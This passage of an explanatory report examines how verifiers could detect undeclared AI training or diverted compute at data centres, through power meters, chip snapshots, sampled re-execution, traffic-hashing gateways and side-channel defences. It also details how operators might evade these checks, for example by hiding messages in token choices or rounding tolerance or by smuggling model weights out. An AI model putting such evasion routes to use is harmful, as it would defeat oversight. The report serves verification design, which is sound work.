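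A site meter is less suitable for detecting a small diversion. In the main simulations, the training run accounted for 90% of the computing load, and the smallest share tested was 20%. If the example's operator trained on the whole site for 36.5 hours, the pulse could be as strong as in the main simulations. If it trained on 500 chips all month, the run would account for only about 5% of the load, a share nobody has tested. Batteries that smooth the site's power could also hide the pulse, and an operator might have installed them to benefit the electricity grid. Some legitimate work, including large batches of inference, also produces a regular pulse.

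### When the hidden work looks like the declared work

All three studies of individual chips asked whether a monitor could distinguish training from other work. An operator may not need to hide that difference:

| Declared work | Undeclared work | Classifier | Signature check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference | Training | Usually raises an alarm | Usually raises an alarm |
| Inference | The same model, for a secret customer | No alarm | No alarm |
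| Training | Similar training of another model | Correctly reports training | Probably no alarm |

If the example's operator spent its 365,000 diverted chip-hours answering a secret customer's queries with the declared model, the current would look the same as for any other customer. The chance of detection would be no higher than the false-alarm rate, however many probes there were. The operator could also use the model to write training data for another model, and a classifier would correctly label that work as inference.

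Nobody has tested a signature check at a site that declares training. In Kimpson's experiments with corrupted references, when he added some ordinary training to the reference, the check accepted a separate run of the same kind from another day but still flagged a different kind of training. A reference for a site that legitimately trains models would have to include training, so the check might accept an undeclared run there in the same way. Scher and Thiergart think that signals such as power are unlikely to show what data or model design a developer used.

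A verifier could limit what chips declared for inference can do. Scher and Thiergart propose dividing the chips into groups, for example of 128, with fast connections inside each group and only slow ones to the rest. At the rate assumed in their example, one group working full-time would need about 12 years to match GPT-4's training. Inspectors could check the cables and network equipment without seeing any code. The limits might also prevent permitted work that needs fast connections, such as generating video, and would become less effective if developers learned to train over slow links.

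*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a proposed treaty text, includes limits on connections alongside measurements of power, heat and network traffic. According to its commentary, measurements from outside would provide only "some clues", and reasonable assurance would probably also require cameras, inspectors or mechanisms on the chips. Limits on connections would not help at a site that declares large training runs, because those runs also need fast connections. To find a second run there, the verifier would have to check the content of the work.

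## Sampling and re-running recorded work

A verifier can check the content of recorded work by doing some of it again, since the same program with the same inputs should give the same result. There is no need to repeat everything. The usual method has three steps:

1. While the work runs, the operator or a device at the site hashes each record, and the verifier receives the hash. This is a commitment, because if the operator later changes the record, the hash will no longer match.
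2. Once the verifier has the hashes, it picks some at random.
3. The operator supplies the matching records to a trusted machine, which runs that work again and compares the results. This step is called re-execution.

The order matters, because an operator who knew the sample in advance would falsify only the other records.

### Snapshots of a model in training

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) introduced the idea of checking AI agreements this way. A model's weights, or parameters, change at every step of training. In Shavit's design, each chip's firmware pauses the chip at random moments and copies the weights in its memory. The operator stores the copy, and the chip keeps a hash of it that only the firmware can write.

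The operator also keeps a transcript of every training run, with the data, the settings and the weights at regular points. If inspectors find a hash on a chip, the operator must produce the transcript of the run that led to it. Repeating the whole run would take as much compute as the original, so the verifier would repeat only segments of it.

Inspectors still choose chips at random, but each chip now holds evidence of its earlier work. Suppose the chips at the example site save a snapshot every ten days on average, the rate Shavit uses. If the operator gives 5% of every chip's hours to hidden training, about 14% of the chips will hold a snapshot of that training after a month. Checking 20 chips would give a 95% chance of finding at least one of these snapshots, while counting or speed-testing the same 20 chips would not reveal the hidden training.

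Shavit also estimated the work needed to monitor ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. Detecting a training run of about 10²⁵ FLOP within a month of its end, with 90% probability, would take about 232,000 chip inspections a year. If each inspector did 1,000 a year, this would require about 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 the IAEA had in 2021.

Shavit presented this as a design with unsolved problems. The firmware cannot easily distinguish training from other work such as climate modelling, so some chips would have to be exempt. Many chips already in use also lack the necessary security features.

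### Why 59 samples can be enough

Suppose that the operator's records cover the whole month. As in the comparison with nuclear inspection, 59 random picks then have a 95% chance of including a false record if 5% of the recorded chip time is false. More generally, if a share s of the recorded chip time is false and the verifier recognises a false record with probability q, then

m = (1 − q × s)ⁿ.

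For a 95% chance of detection, the verifier needs this many picks:

| False share of chip time | q = 1 | q = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 119 |
| 1% | 299 | 598 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 5,990 |

These numbers are close to those for a chip count, but the verifier is sampling intervals of chip time, so the sample can include work that ended before any inspector arrived. If the whole site did hidden work for one block of 36.5 hours, 59 intervals drawn at random from the month's records would have a 95% chance of including at least one from that block. The chance is the same if the operator spreads the same amount of hidden work over every day.

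The verifier has to choose chip-hours at random and look up the job each one belongs to. If it chose from a list of jobs instead, the operator could put all 365,000 false chip-hours into a single job, and 59 random picks from a list of 10,000 jobs would include that job only 0.6% of the time.

The chips in a large training run work in step, so the verifier cannot re-run each of the 59 chip-hours separately, which would take almost no compute. Repeating one hour of a run on 8,000 chips takes 8,000 chip-hours. Repeating 59 such hours takes 472,000 chip-hours, or 6.5% of the site's monthly capacity, which is more than the operator diverted. Re-running one-minute intervals instead would reduce that share to about 0.1%, but the operator would have to save the model's state far more often so that a re-run could start at any chosen minute.

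### AFTUNE's spot checks

*Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes AFTUNE, a working system that divides training into still smaller pieces. It is for customers who pay a cloud company to fine-tune a model, which means training an existing model further on the customer's data. A language model passes data through a stack of layers. AFTUNE treats a few layers over a few training steps as one block, and saves and hashes the values that enter and leave it. A checker can then re-run that block without the rest of the model.

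Keeping these records slowed the training of language models with 8 and 14 billion parameters by 11–36%, depending on block size. With the largest blocks tested, the smaller model produced 131 GB of records in 74 seconds of training. A month at that rate would produce about 4.7 petabytes (4.7 million gigabytes). An operator could also use the slowdown to hide work. If the verifier allowed for an 18% slowdown and the operator secretly reduced it to 12%, about 5% of the chips' time would become free.

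Jin and colleagues give an example in which a company has altered 10% of 1,000 blocks and the customer checks ten blocks, or 1% of the total. The chance of detection is about 65%. This is lower than the 95% in the earlier example, even though the share of false blocks is twice as large, because the customer checks only ten. Checking 29 blocks would raise the chance to 95%. If the company had altered only 5% of the blocks, checking ten would detect it about 40% of the time.

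The chance of detection also depends on how many blocks the operator has to alter. Skipping a quarter of the training steps affects every layer, and checking 5% of the blocks detects it 87% of the time. Changing a fifth of the model's parameters at a single step affects very few blocks, and checking 30% of them detects it only about half the time. A 5% time diversion is more like skipping steps, because the operator cannot fit 365,000 false chip-hours into a few blocks if each block represents little chip time.

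AFTUNE checks whether the company did the work it promised. A company that did all of it correctly and used the remaining hours for something else would pass every check.

### From network traffic to a re-run

Recording network traffic gives the verifier evidence that does not depend on the operator choosing what to log. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* describes a gateway that would hash everything entering or leaving a data centre. The paper's first-named author, Naci Cankaya, also works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation concerned with risks from advanced AI. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft hosted by MIRI, places similar equipment in a larger system. Together they would work like this:

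1. All traffic passes through network taps, devices that copy the data on a cable. The gateway also overwrites unused fields in each packet and sends packets on a fixed schedule, because an operator could hide messages in either the fields or the timing.
2. The gateway hashes the contents of the packets in groups and sends only the hashes to the verifier. A glass splitter gives the operator a copy of that signal, so the operator can check that nothing else is leaving.
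3. The operator stores the contents, along with a list of the prompts and answers that belong to each hash.
4. Later, perhaps months later, the verifier picks hashes at random.
5. The operator sends the matching contents to a sealed room at the site. Computers there check the hashes, run the declared model on the recorded prompts and compare the answers.
6. The computers also check whether the work was allowed, for example whether the model is on an approved list.
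7. If the work passes, the verifier learns only that. If it fails, the computers report which hashes look suspicious.

For chips that serve customers, Cankaya suggests drawing the boundary around groups of a few hundred. Training is harder to monitor because many more chips exchange data. The verifier would need either a much larger boundary or taps on the fast internal links, where it could probably record only random samples.

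*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* estimates that an operator with 100,000 chips answering queries without a break would store at most 1,260 petabytes a year, on hard drives costing about €22.5 million. That is less than 1% of the cost of such a data centre. The estimate is deliberately high because it assumes that every token leaves in its own packet with about 200 bytes of formatting. The example site would need a tenth as much. Cankaya's target is for the complete system to cost less than 10% of the monitored hardware, and ideally less than 1%, but nobody has priced a full system.

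Most of the parts exist only as designs or small demonstrations:

| Part | What exists |
|---|---|
| Chips that save snapshots of weights | A design |
| Records and spot checks for fine-tuning | Working code, which Jin and colleagues tested on several models |
| Ordinary network taps | Commercial products; Deutsche Börse uses 60 devices to record traffic at its Frankfurt exchange |
| The gateway | A design and a software simulation |
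| Exact re-runs on different hardware | A demonstration with one model of 4 billion parameters |
| The sealed room | A design |

The gateway simulation handled about 39 megabits per second, while a typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits, over 2,500 times as much. Engineers have built faster devices for parts of the job, so speed may not be the main obstacle. Nobody has yet tested the whole system against an operator who is trying to cheat.

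### True records and missing records

A successful re-run shows that a record is true, but it does not show that the set of records is complete. If the example's operator simply leaves its 365,000 diverted chip-hours out, every record the verifier picks will pass. The operator has several other ways to account for those hours:

| What the operator does | What re-running finds | What else could expose it |
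|---|---|---|
| Leaves the hours out | Nothing; every record passes | Complete capture or a compute balance |
| Invents jobs and their results | Results that do not match | Nothing else needed |
| Records a real job twice | Nothing; both copies pass | A search for duplicates |
| Overstates the hours of real jobs | Nothing; the results match | Timing the re-run on the same type of chip |
| Claims that the chips were idle | Nothing to re-run | Memory tests during the idle hours |

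The figure of 59 samples therefore applies only if the operator fills the gap with invented jobs. In the other cases, q is zero if the check only compares results.

The gateway captures all traffic that crosses it, but work that stays inside the data centre produces none. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* states that the gateway would stop an operator from getting secret results out but would not directly prevent the secret work. The paper argues that if enough declared work passes the check, the chips would have had no time for anything else. This argument is a compute balance and has the same weakness, since the verifier must know how much work the chips could have done.

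Re-running sampled jobs can make that balance more accurate. The verifier can time them on the same type of chip to measure their utilisation, instead of relying on an industry average. In the earlier example, a constant error of 1.5% of capacity meant the verifier could never reliably find a diversion below 4.9%. If timed re-runs reduced the constant error to 0.5%, that limit would fall to about 1.6%. Cankaya also proposes comparing the work a site produced with a simulation of its hardware, but has not yet published a method.

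The gateway could also help detect a diversion that power signals cannot reveal, in which the declared model answers a secret customer's questions. The answers have to leave the site, so the gateway would hash them and the operator would have to explain them if challenged. But the operator could attribute them to an ordinary customer, and a re-run would confirm only which model produced them. Cankaya suggests having AI systems in the sealed room read the sampled conversations to find forbidden uses. A front company's conversation would probably still pass if it looked legitimate.

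Hidden training is harder to find by sampling traffic than by sampling chip time, because a month of training might produce only one file worth sending. At 2,000 tokens per second per chip and 200 bytes per token, the example site would send out about 10.5 petabytes a month. A stolen 1-terabyte model disguised as ordinary answers would make up about 0.01% of that traffic. Fifty-nine random samples of traffic would have about a 0.6% chance of including any part of the model, and the verifier would need about 31,500 samples for a 95% chance. If the hidden training took 5% of the chips' hours, 59 random samples of chip time would have about a 95% chance of including some of it.

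Checking 31,500 samples may still be feasible. If each hash covered 150 tokens, re-running all the samples would take one chip about 40 minutes at full throughput. The actual time would be longer, because the chip would also have to process the prompts, and imitating another type of chip is slow.

### When an honest re-run gives a different result

Computers round numbers during calculations, so the result can depend slightly on the order of the additions. A different chip, or the same chip processing a different number of requests at once, may add the numbers in another order. A re-run can therefore differ slightly from the original even if the operator was honest.

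One solution, used by AFTUNE, is to accept small differences between the recorded and re-run results. Jin and colleagues tested whether someone could cheat while staying within the tolerance. In training, the changes needed to corrupt a model were far larger than the rounding errors. In inference with a common 16-bit format, the rounding errors were large enough to hide deliberate changes to the model's output. A 32-bit format solved this problem by reducing the errors by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000, but it is slower and uses more energy.

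Tolerance also gives an operator a way to smuggle data past the gateway. Models usually choose each token partly at random, so the operator could pick tokens that encode a hidden message. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* estimates that the rounding differences leave room for about 0.1 bits per token, even if the verifier knows the random numbers the model was supposed to use. At the example site's full output of 20 million tokens per second, that is 2 megabits per second, enough to smuggle out a 1-terabyte model in about 46 days. The operator would have to control every answer to reach that rate.

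The other solution is to reproduce the original rounding exactly. Cankaya would have the operator log the type of chip, the exact weights, the software versions, how it divided the model among chips and the number of requests in each batch. Only the number of requests changes constantly while a model serves customers. With this information, even a different type of computer can imitate the original order of additions. Cankaya has demonstrated this with a small model, but the program is not yet optimised for speed.

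Some re-runs will still fail because of software bugs or hardware faults. If one honest record in 1,000 failed, a sample of 59 would include at least one failure about 6% of the time, and a sample of 3,000 would do so about 95% of the time. The verifier could repeat a failed check on other hardware before accusing anyone, but a record corrupted by a fault during the original work would fail every time, just as a false record would. Cankaya therefore wants both sides to measure how often honest failures happen and agree in advance how to investigate them. A missing record, or one that does not match its hash, is a clearer case, and Cankaya would treat it as an outright failure by the operator.

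### Whose computer does the re-run?

The machine that re-runs the work needs access to model weights, training data and customers' conversations, which an operator will not want to show a rival. Hashes hide most of this information until the verifier picks a record, but very short records can be guessed. If each hash covered a single token, a verifier could hash all 200,000 or so possible tokens and compare the results to recover the text. Hashing about 100 packets together prevents this.

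AFTUNE re-runs blocks inside a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor that even the computer's owner is not supposed to be able to read or alter. The environment is in the cloud company's data centre, so the weights never leave, and the customer receives only the result. This arrangement is reasonable for a commercial customer, but Jin and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee fails if someone breaks the protection, as a state might.

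Cankaya doubts that rival states will ever trust the same complex chip. The sealed room would instead hold at least three sets of computers, one trusted by the operator, one by the verifier and one by a third party. Each set would receive the same records and run the same check, and no result would leave the room unless the results from all the sets matched. Both sides would still need to trust some simple shared parts, such as the glass splitters that copy signals, but inspectors can examine those under a microscope.

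Re-running a large model takes powerful AI chips, which the verifier may not be able to make itself. Cankaya proposes pairing an untrusted AI chip with a small, simple device that the verifier trusts. The device sends the chip the recorded inputs but not the recorded answer, so the chip has to do the calculation instead of copying the result. The device then compares the chip's answer with the recorded one.

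The room would need stricter security than the rest of the site, because the verifier's computers would handle the operator's secrets. Even a deliberate fault could leak one bit of information, since the verifier would notice that no result had arrived. Cankaya suggests the two sides agree on a maximum number of faults and investigate if the verifier's equipment exceeds it.

Zero-knowledge proofs could eventually replace the room. They prove mathematically that a calculation was correct and reveal nothing else about the data. Cankaya cites a system that took 803 seconds on an A100 to prove one pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens. At that speed, 59 proofs would take about 13 hours on one chip, which is practical. Larger models would take longer, and current proofs do not exactly reproduce how ordinary AI chips round numbers.

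### Traffic that bypasses the taps

All of this assumes that data can leave only through the monitored cables. An operator might hide a radio transmitter in a server, or send signals along the power lines. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) considers how to block these routes with metal enclosures, filters, jamming, sensors and unannounced inspections. It estimates that the parts would cost less than 1% of the price of the monitored cluster. The estimate comes from a three-week survey of published research, and nobody has tested the defences as a complete system.

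The aim is to limit leaks to a few kilobits per second, because stopping them completely would be much more expensive. At 5 kilobits per second, an operator would need more than three years to smuggle out a model with 70 billion parameters. Secretly serving customers would be almost as impractical, because a token takes at most about 17 bits and the leak could therefore carry only around 300 tokens per second. In comparison, 5% of the example site's chips could generate a million tokens per second.

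Small results are harder to contain. An operator could use the diverted hours for research and send out only the conclusions, such as which of two training methods worked better. A 100-token summary would take about a third of a second to send.
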